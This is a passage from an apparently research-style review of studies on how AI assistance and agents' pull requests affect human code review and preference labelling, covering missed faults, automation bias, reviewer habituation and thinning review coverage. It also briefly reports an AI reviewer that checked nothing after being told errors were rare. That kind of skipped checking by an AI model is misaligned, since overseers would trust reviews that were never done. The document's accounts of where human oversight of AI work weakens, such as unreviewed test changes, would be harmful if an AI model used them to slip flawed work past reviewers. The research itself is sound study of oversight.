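| Typical share of planted issues reported | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported, planted or not | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

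ChatGPT's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted issues, and the developers who received them reported only about 50% in their final reviews. If they kept everything correct in the AI review, they found roughly 14% of the issues it had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Developers without an AI review found about half of all the issues. The issues ChatGPT missed were probably harder than average, so this comparison exaggerates the loss. But developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on fewer different lines, which suggests that they searched less of the program themselves.

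Most of what the longer reviews added was minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, ChatGPT's additional findings averaged 1.6, and the additional findings people made without it averaged 1.8, though the two raters often differed slightly. ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

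Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. Tufano and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers considered the issues valid, but nobody independently counted the false alarms. The complete reviews don't show whether developers would have rejected a false comment, because the comments in those reviews on the planted issues were all correct.

The differences in time and confidence were not significant. Even a perfect list of issues didn't save time, presumably because the developers had to understand and check each comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and also found that those who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the amount of code to review. But overloaded developers may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so it may still save time.

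Whether an incomplete review helps depends on how many of the faults it covers. Let f be the share of faults that the AI flags, a the share of flagged faults that the person then reports, and b the share of unflagged faults that the person finds. Then:

detection rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Suppose a reviewer finds 50% of the faults without help. When shown an AI review, the same person reports 90% of the faults the AI flagged but finds only 30% of the others. If the AI flags 20% of the faults, the reviewer's detection rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. If it flags 80%, the rate rises to 78%. The AI review improves detection only if it flags more than a third of the faults.

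In these terms, the complete reviews added findings, while ChatGPT's reviews mostly shifted reviewers' attention and added small points. Current models are far better than GPT-4 at finding bugs, so they should cover a larger share of the bugs. Separately, people may or may not have changed how they treat unflagged code.

### Reading the code before the hint

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the code themselves before they open the AI review. This should preserve their own search, but the experiment didn't include a group that worked this way. Developers may also dislike it. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an AI review shown at the start with an assistant that developers could consult when they wanted. The developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, although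 this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The comparison was about preference, and developers may like starting with an AI review because it leaves them less to search for.

People who form their own opinion first can still miss an AI's errors. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the experts who caught only 44% of the planted errors had scored every teaching video themselves before they saw the AI's scores. Nobody saw the AI's scores from the start, so the experiment can't show whether scoring first helped.

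### OpenAI's critic models

OpenAI tried giving similar help to the people who label its training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments.

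Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often. The contractors therefore mainly reduced false alarms, and CriticGPT supplied most of the additional findings.

This is a better result than with ChatGPT's reviews, probably because CriticGPT was much stronger than the people it helped. It caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to the difficulty of some bugs and a lack of knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. An AI review that covers most of what a person would find can add a lot even if the person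 searches less.

CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. Its approach of having a person check the AI's comments may still apply, but it is risky where the AI misses a whole category of faults, because the person who might have noticed them is busy checking the comments.

### What AI reviewers still leave to people

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how uneven AI bug detection can be. In one experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. In another, four models reviewed five functions whose bugs required knowledge of a particular field, and the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. One of these functions used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In an earlier run of tests, the AI reviewed this function five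 times, and each time it questioned whether the data were sorted and then declared the function correct. Anyone who started from such a review would have had a reason to check the sorting but would have been reassured about the rest of the function.

People and AI reviewers can also notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with 447 improvements that people had suggested on GitHub. ChatGPT made only 10% of those suggestions. It also raised many points that the people hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful. So a person and an AI could find much more together than either does alone, as long as the person still looks for what they would have found without the AI.

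Direct evidence on that condition remains scarce for code. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still relied on the experiment by Tufano and colleagues for evidence of how AI reviews affect human reviewers. In the same month, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* listed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the effects that researchers have yet to study in reviews of AI-written pull requests.

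### When the AI's verdict is wrong

Recent experiments outside programming have tested how people respond to incorrect AI advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences with the help of an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning, people did worse on the cases it got wrong than without help. The analysis covered cases in which the AI's confidence was relatively low, and adding its confidence score didn't remove the problem. Showing two AI outputs, one supporting each verdict, seemed to reduce it.

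*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) also found that the way AI help was presented made a large difference. Participants had to choose which legal provision applied to a piece of online content. Some got a conventional AI recommendation with an explanation. Others got "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the person. When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative version chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than those with the conventional one. This result compares two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either was better than none.

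People also seem to want to see the evidence behind an AI's output. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, considered it more important than anything else. They engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the output than when they had to follow a link. For the carpet answers, this would favour showing the annotator a manufacturer's warning about bleach and wool rather than a message that the left answer is better, because the annotator can check whether the warning applies but can only trust or distrust the message.

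Reviewers' beliefs about who or what wrote the code could also affect how they review it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing code with planted faults, some of it labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely, so a label alone may not lead them to find more faults.

A false claim about reliability had a far stronger effect on an AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). When researchers told the reviewer that 3% of the items were wrong, when in fact 30% were, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true figure, it checked something in all 40. People may react less strongly, but researchers could easily repeat the experiment with them by giving two groups the same answers, telling one group that errors are rare, and counting how many planted errors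 each group finds.

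## Records and surveys of code review in use

Sites like GitHub keep every pull request, comment and approval, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of reviews from people's normal work. But nobody planted faults in this code, so the records don't show how many faults reviewers missed. Nobody assigned files or reviewers at random either, which makes causes hard to establish.

### What reviewers find

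Most of the faults that reviewers find concern maintainability and wouldn't make the program fail. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2008) classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews and found that about 75% were maintainability faults. According to Rahman and colleagues, Siy and Votta found the same share.

The Lucent inspections fit this pattern, because only about a quarter of the genuine problems reviewers noted affected how the program worked. Siy also worked on the Lucent experiment, so the two results may not be independent.

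These figures don't show that reviewers are worse at spotting bugs than maintainability issues. Suppose a change contains 20 maintainability issues and four bugs, and a reviewer finds 30% of the issues and half of the bugs. The review then lists six maintainability issues and two bugs, so 75% of its findings are about maintainability, even though the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs. Developers also usually test a program before they submit it, which removes some bugs but hardly any misleading names.

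### Review coverage and later faults

If review prevents bugs, the parts of a program that get less of it should have more bugs later. McIntosh and colleagues looked for this pattern in three open-source projects in *The impact of code review coverage and code review participation on software quality* (2014). Coverage is the share of changes that someone reviewed. Participation is how actively reviewers took part, for example whether they discussed a change before approving it. They estimated that components with low coverage had up to two extra bugs after release, and those with low participation up to five.

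The link between review measures and defects looks weaker in a later replication. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on data from one of the three projects, the software toolkit Qt, and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of the review measures changed from release to release and depended on which other measures the model included. For one Qt release, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects between components (on a logarithmic scale) with the review measures and 61% without them. For the next release, the figures were 66% and 64%. A component's size, number of authors and earlier defects were better predictors.

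These measures rise and fall together, which is part of the difficulty. Large components that change frequently tend to have more reviews, reviewers and bugs, so a statistical model can't reliably separate the effects of size, frequency of change and review on bugs. When Krutauz and colleagues mapped how the measures relate to each other, they found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, changes that nobody discussed were often in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more. McIntosh, whom they consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

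This is only weak evidence against review itself. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its records contain almost no unreviewed code for comparison. The number of reviewers and comments may also be a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code.

### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk had unusually good data on review speed for *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who used the Personal Software Process, in which people review their own code and log their time and the defects they find, including those found only in testing. Slower reviews found a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

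People reviewing a colleague's pull request may need to read at a different speed, because they know the code less well than its author but are also less attached to it. They rarely seem to read as slowly as 200 lines an hour. In Baum and colleagues' experiment on change size, participants averaged about 220 lines an hour even on the small change, and they read the large ones much faster.

Ordinary review records are a poor source for reading speed because they show when a reviewer responded but not when they started reading. If a change of 500 lines waits for three hours and a reviewer then reads it in five minutes and approves it, the reading speed is 6,000 lines an hour, but dividing the lines by the total time gives only 162. Krutauz and colleagues counted reviews faster than 200 lines an hour as rushed, and a measure like this can miss many rushed reviews if it includes waiting time.

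### File position and later bug fixes

Rahman and colleagues used much larger records to ask whether a file's place in the list affects how many bugs reviewers miss. They analysed 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects. They looked for latent bugs, which pass review and are fixed later. They counted a file as having had a latent bug at review if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" or "crash" in the developer's description.

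By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a latent bug, compared with 61.5% in position 30. These high rates don't mean that most reviewed files contain bugs, because the study's 756,814 file records cover only files that someone changed again.

The method can also attribute a bug to the wrong review. Suppose a developer introduces a bug in January, someone else makes a harmless change to the same file in March, and a third person fixes the bug in May. The method would attribute the bug to the March review. SZZ, the usual method for tracing a bug to its source, at least uses the lines that the fix changed.

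Even taken at face value, the effect of position is tiny. Files with latent bugs had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. If someone picked one file from each group at random, the one with the latent bug would come later in the list about 51% of the time, according to the paper's test statistics, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference is statistically significant mainly because there are so many files.

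File position is also confounded with pull request size, since only a pull request with at least 30 files has a 30th. Rahman and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping files by relative position, and still found a small association. They did not account for how complicated each file was or how often developers changed it, so a project's naming habits could explain some of the association, as with comment counts.

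The seeded-defect experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much stronger evidence that position matters, because it moved the same defect between the first and last file. The records can't confirm how large the effect is in practice. Many reviewers don't follow the listed order, and wrongly labelled files would make even a strong effect look weaker. Differences between files could also create a false effect.

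### The puzzle of the ten-file pull request

Later fixes became less common and then more common again as the number of files in a pull request grew. The latent bug rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35.1% for those with ten, and was above 59% for those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers get too little context from very small pull requests and are overwhelmed by very large ones.

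That may be part of the reason, but many small pull requests probably fix troublesome files that soon need fixing again. Reviewers' memory and need for context also don't readily explain such a deep dip at ten files. A few projects with tools that routinely change ten files at once could produce it too. The researchers warn against treating ten files as an ideal size, and a team would have little reason to enlarge a smaller change to reach it.

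The results on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would get any comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files multiply the odds by 0.913¹⁰, or about 0.4. If a file in a two-file pull request has a 50% chance of getting a comment, a similar file in a twelve-file one has about a 29% chance. In this example, the average number of files with comments rises from one to about 3.4, while the number of files to check rises sixfold.

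### Why commented files were not safer

Rahman and colleagues found that files with latent bugs had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after accounting for the size of the pull request. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". One might expect the opposite, because a comment suggests that somebody looked at the file.

Comments could still have prevented many bugs. Reviewers comment more on complicated files, which are also more likely to need later fixes, just as people who often see a doctor tend to be less healthy. An invented example has 100 complicated files and 100 simple ones. Reviewers comment on 75 of the complicated files and 25 of the simple ones, and a comment reduces a file's risk of a later fix by a quarter.

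| | Complicated files later fixed | Simple files later fixed | All files later fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With comments | 45 of 75 (60%) | 3.75 of 25 (15%) | 49% |
| Without comments | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 35% |

Comments help both risky and less risky files, yet files with comments look worse overall because the risky ones attract more comments. To isolate the effect of the comments, researchers would have to compare equally risky files or randomly choose which files get a closer review.

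Many comments also have little to do with bugs. If three-quarters of review findings concern maintainability, reviewers can discuss a file's names and structure at length and still miss a wrong calculation. A lack of comments is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the file carefully and found nothing wrong, or may never have opened it.

### What developers say about file order

Before this study, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers about how they review pull requests with several files. Of those who answered the question, 10.2% considered alphabetical file order optimal, 53.9% considered it suboptimal, and the rest were neutral. Still, 42.4% said they followed it. Supporters liked that it is predictable and makes files easy to find again. Critics complained that it separates related files and puts important code at the end of the list, so they reach it when they are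 already tired.

Some developers said they comment on one file and then find that a later file makes the comment irrelevant. This wastes their time and the author's, but defect counts don't capture it. About 41% said they rearrange the files in their heads or use other tools to get around the order in which they're shown. One developer keeps the next three to six files in mind, which leaves less working memory for the review.

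The survey's summary overstates developers' certainty. It states that 63.9% "expressed concern that the default ordering may cause them to miss bugs". When asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs, only about 8% answered yes, and the rest of the 63.9% answered "maybe". The summary also reports that 57.6% said alphabetical order causes problems such as more context switching, but in the results, 57.6% is the share who use an order other than alphabetical.

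"Maybe" is arguably the best answer to this question. A developer who misses a bug in the last file doesn't notice missing it, and when the bug causes trouble months later, probably won't remember where the file was in the list. Participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues couldn't tell either, even right after the review. A survey can show that developers find a file order annoying or tiring, but not how many bugs they miss because of it.

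The sample may also lean towards people with strong opinions. The researchers' invitations reached 6,157 addresses, and 1,392 people responded, though some of them may have heard about the survey from others. Most were experienced, and almost half had worked in software development for more than 16 years.

About two-thirds of respondents wanted to be able to choose the order themselves. One simple alternative is to put the files with the most changed lines first. Bagirov and colleagues tested this on 9,475 reviews from IntelliJ IDEA. They scored each review as 1 divided by the position of the first file that had received a comment, so the score is 1 if that file is at the top and 0.5 if it is second. The average score was 0.560 with the most-changed files first, 0.538 in alphabetical order and 0.491 in random order.

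The small gain may understate the benefit, because reviewers had seen the files in alphabetical order. They probably commented more on files near the top, which gave alphabetical order an advantage. On the other hand, the score counts every commented file as one that needed attention, and longer changes have more lines to comment on whether or not they contain bugs.

### Rising approval of agents' pull requests

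Agents submit so many pull requests that some people have now reviewed dozens of them, so researchers can study how their reviews change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as Devin and GitHub's Copilot. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' work at the time and divided them into ten equal groups.

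| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, people only commented, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that they rejected most of the work. The comparison of tenths may also exaggerate the change, because if the latest tenth contains mostly people who review a great deal, part of the rise could reflect a different mix of reviewers. Comparing the first and second half of each person's reviews avoids this problem. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

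Yu and colleagues consider three possible explanations for the rise. The first is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after a long run of acceptable pull requests. The second is justified trust, because the agents' code may have improved or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. The third is that reviewers had too much to do. The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests longer queues but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

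Their data rule out some simpler possibilities. The pull requests did not get smaller over time, and reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient towards everyone. Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Someone who carefully reads a flawless pull request will approve it, perhaps without commenting, so better code would produce the same correlation.

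They also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In models fitted to each person's reviews, more experience went with more approval for 65% of reviewers, while a later date went with more approval for only 46%. This is weak evidence against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation, because a person's experience and the date always increase together, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the models can't separate their effects well.

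The missing measurement is code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and if the updates removed half of the bugs, reviewers would have been right to approve more. An experiment could settle much of this by planting similar faults in agents' pull requests and recording how many reviewers catch as they gain experience:

| Explanation | Expected result |
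|---|---|
| Habituation | Experienced reviewers miss more of the planted faults, even when they have plenty of time |
| Justified trust | Natural faults have become rarer, and any decline in checking costs little |
| Workload | Reviewers miss more planted faults when their queue is long and fewer when it shrinks |

More than one explanation could be true at once. Better code gives people a good reason to trust agents, and that trust may lead them to miss the remaining bugs.

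### More review of agents' work, but less discussion

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without any human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite trend found by Yu and colleagues, who studied only people already reviewing agents' work. More pull requests could get a review while each review became lighter.

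Teams also seem to be taking more time over agents' work. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the median for human-written pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Over the whole period, about half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones.

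In projects that sometimes skipped review, whether a change was reviewed depended on its type. Agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, reorganisations of code 41% and bug fixes 25%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that teams decide what to review by perceived risk. That is sensible for most harmless-looking changes, but skipping review of tests is questionable because a faulty test can hide bugs.

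The figures depend heavily on how researchers average them. If every project counts equally, the average share of human-written pull requests without review rises from about 14% to 30.5%, presumably because many small projects have nobody to review code. The average for agents' pull requests is 34.5%, so the two hardly differ by this measure.

### Fewer comments per thousand lines in AI research

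Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined human review in 2,135 public repositories for AI research and development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces in these repositories, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, human comments per thousand lines were at 46% of their early 2024 level for pull requests without signs of AI use and 36% for those with such signs.

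These percentages suggest that people are paying much less attention, but the amount of code in a typical pull request also changed. The averages below follow from the paper's monthly figures and cover merged pull requests that a person reviewed, excluding those from the accounts that submitted the most.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
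| Lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. If they had stayed at 1.45, the larger pull requests alone would have lowered the rate from 3.96 comments per thousand lines to about 2.4. Pull requests with and without detected AI use received nearly the same number of comments each, so the gap between them in the last row comes almost entirely from their difference in length.

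Whether longer pull requests should get more comments depends on what is in them. If all the additional lines need checking, the fall in the comment rate is worrying, and the experiments on size suggest that reviewers will miss more defects. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which people often have no reason to read. AI tools may also catch more problems before a human reviewer sees the code. The group without detected AI use isn't a clean comparison, because many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request.

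People consistently reviewed close to 80% of pull requests at all in that group, and about 70% in most months where the researchers detected AI use. For 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share of merged pull requests that people reviewed fell from around half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the fall seems to come from newer or less active repositories. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, and some of the accounts' pull requests may be routine updates that need little review.

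## Experiments on judging responses together or one at a time

If a site always shows two answers side by side, researchers can't use its records to learn what people would have noticed if they had read each answer alone. To find out, they have to present the same kind of material both ways, as several researchers have done with chatbot answers and machine translations.

### How often choices and ratings disagree

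People who label AI responses can choose between two responses or rate each one on a scale. Ratings also imply a choice, since a response rated 5 beats one rated 4. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model much weaker than current ones. Annotators rated responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of those ratings, picked the better of two or called them equal.

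| Ratings compared with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. But most of those disagreements involve a tie, and people also disagree when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time, which is the 40.6% of cases where they match plus half of the 45.0% where only one gives a tie. The comparison is rough because the 62.7% compares one person with a majority, but it gives no sign that changing the format alters the verdict more than changing the annotator does.

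The format could still affect which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the picks of the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, and those of the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the picks of the model trained on choices no longer had an advantage.

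In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two responses and had them rate each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then say which was better and by how much. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Because they could see both responses throughout, this result compares a coarse scale with a finer one and provides little evidence about reading responses separately.

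Wang and colleagues conclude that choices can reveal differences that ratings miss. This is plausible, because two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But their procedure can also turn guesses into a consistent preference. Annotators could not call two responses equally good. Each pair usually received three to five judgements, and the researchers averaged the three most similar. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator tosses a coin to decide which is "slightly better". Three annotators will all pick the same response 25% of the time. With five annotators, at least three will always pick the same one, so the average will always show a preference. Some of the 45.5% is therefore probably noise.

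### Which format brings more agreement

Annotators often agree slightly more when they choose between responses than when they rate them one at a time. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human judgements of responses in ten Indian languages for *PARIKSHA*. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.54 for choices and 0.49 for ratings.

A newer experiment suggests one reason is that people choosing between two items don't need to agree on what each score means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality in both formats. Their individual rankings had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's ranking when they chose between two items, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items one at a time. They used the rating scale very differently, with one expert giving the lowest or highest score to 10% of the items and another to 81%.

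This advantage isn't universal. Three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, agreed on 57.6% of pairwise choices but on 74.6% of yes-or-no labels for the same conversations. For one pair of raters, kappa for the choices was slightly below zero, so they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Two people can want different things from a comforting reply, and seeing two replies side by side doesn't resolve that difference.

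Researchers can also raise agreement by removing disagreements from the data. Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar judgements per pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no clear winner. The higher figure reflects an easier set of pairs, not better work by the annotators.

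### Which format reveals more factual errors

The most detailed evidence on errors comes from a study of professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had them mark every error in machine translations of news, once with a single translation shown and once with two translations of the same text side by side. The same three translators judged each translation both ways.

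| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Shared errors marked in the same place, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Shared errors marked in the same place, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% |

(Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for more than two annotators.)

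The biggest difference is in errors that occur in both translations. Translators who saw the two side by side could check whether a mistranslated name in one was also in the other. When they saw the translations separately, they often marked such an error in only one, which made the other look better even though both contained it.

This finding does not necessarily contradict the theory that a side-by-side display hides shared faults, because the translators had to mark every error. An annotator who only picks a winner has no reason to mention a fault on both sides. The figures also leave out any error that translators missed in both translations, because nobody had planted errors or knew how many there were.

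Translators who saw the translations side by side also marked serious errors of meaning more often in the Chinese-to-English translations, but not in the English-to-German ones. Part of the increase came from translators relabelling terminology or style errors as accuracy errors. But when Song and colleagues looked through 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that translators hadn't marked when seeing the translations one at a time.

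These results favour comparison, but the translators marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024, so they may have recognised some passages or become stricter in the meantime. Some of the extra marks could also be false alarms.

In a third set-up, the translators chose the better translation without marking errors. This cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. Agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs, hardly higher than for single translations. Much of the benefit of the side-by-side display therefore seems to depend on asking people to mark errors.

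Most annotators in the study by Watts and colleagues similarly found choosing between responses easier than rating them, because they didn't have to examine every aspect of a response. The rating task asked whether a response contained made-up facts, so they had to search online, which took longer. Annotators may need a direct question about errors more than a particular way of displaying responses, just as the reviewers found far more security faults after someone asked them to look for them.

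The study by Bansal and colleagues doesn't settle which format favours accuracy. According to its summary, people rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones when choosing between answers. In an example the paper discusses, however, the annotators who chose preferred the denser answer, and those who rated marked it down for being dense.

### First or second, left or right

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The helpfulness ratings had a similar gap, with Response 2 ahead in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. That fits the second explanation, but annotators saw both responses when they gave those ratings, so position could have affected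 the ratings too.

Swapping the order of the responses distinguishes between the two explanations. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the responses in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same in more than 90% of cases on average. This is compatible with the gap in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If position alone decided 5% of pairs, always in favour of the second response, that response would lead by 5 points and 95% of verdicts would still stay the same after a swap.

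More recent figures on position effects in people are hard to interpret. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a dataset of 27,734 comparisons with randomised positions. But if the researchers shuffled the responses after people had voted, the split would be about 50% even if position had affected the votes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each expert chose the item labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. That would suggest a position effect if the order was random, but the A items may also have been better.

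AI judges are a poor guide to how response order affects people. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tended to choose the first, and when the order was swapped, they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

File position in code review seems to affect people much more. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the detection rate for one defect fell from 61% in the first of five files to 36% in the last. The effect is probably smaller with two responses, because anyone choosing between them must at least look at both, and two short answers may fit on one screen, where it is easy to go back. Someone reviewing thirty files reaches the last one after much more reading and can approve the change without opening it.

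But choices can also hide an effect of position on whether annotators notice an error. Suppose 60% of annotators notice the bleach when it is in the left carpet answer, only 40% notice it on the right, and those who miss it choose at random. Annotators then pick the harmless answer 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time in the first case and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% in the second. The 20-point difference in detection becomes a 10-point difference in choices. If only one pair in ten contains such a fault, the overall difference between left and right shrinks to about one point. A small left–right gap across all pairs therefore can't rule out that annotators read the second response less carefully. To test that, researchers would have to plant the same error on either side and ask people to mark it.

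### When both responses are wrong

Watts and colleagues looked at pairs in which both responses contained made-up facts, according to human ratings. In the pairwise task, people still chose one response as better in 53% of these pairs, although they could have declared a tie. GPT-4 chose one in 87% of the same pairs.

A rater can reasonably choose between two flawed responses, since an answer with a wrong date may be much better than one that invents a medicine. But the label records only which response won, so it doesn't show that both had errors. In *PARIKSHA*, the tie option didn't solve this, because it covered both "equally good" and "equally bad".

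The label also gives the reward model no information about an error that both responses share, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 3 fit the label as well as −5 and −7.

A forced choice also hides whether annotators could see a difference at all. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) tested 18 developers on pairs of programs in which one was known to be better. Three developers judged each pair, and the paper scores a tie as half right. Its scores and tie rates imply the following split:

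| What made one program better | Chose the better program | Called it a tie | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The official scores are 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. The security score is lowest largely because the developers saw no difference in most pairs. When they did choose a program as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time. If the researchers had forced them to guess, the security score would still have been about 60%, but it would have looked like poor judgement about everything instead of good judgement about the few faults they noticed. A team could respond to poor judgement with better instructions, but if reviewers are missing faults, it needs people who know more about security.

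Wang and colleagues forced a choice to stop annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences. They allowed "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless, but excluded those verdicts from the preference data.

Newer projects record more detail. The guidelines in *REPA* (2025), a study of chatbot answers in Russian, ask annotators to compare two answers separately for each type of error. The options are "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" and "both are bad", and a single error is enough to mark an answer as bad. Annotators then record their overall preference separately. With these labels, a developer can see when annotators preferred an answer despite a factual error.

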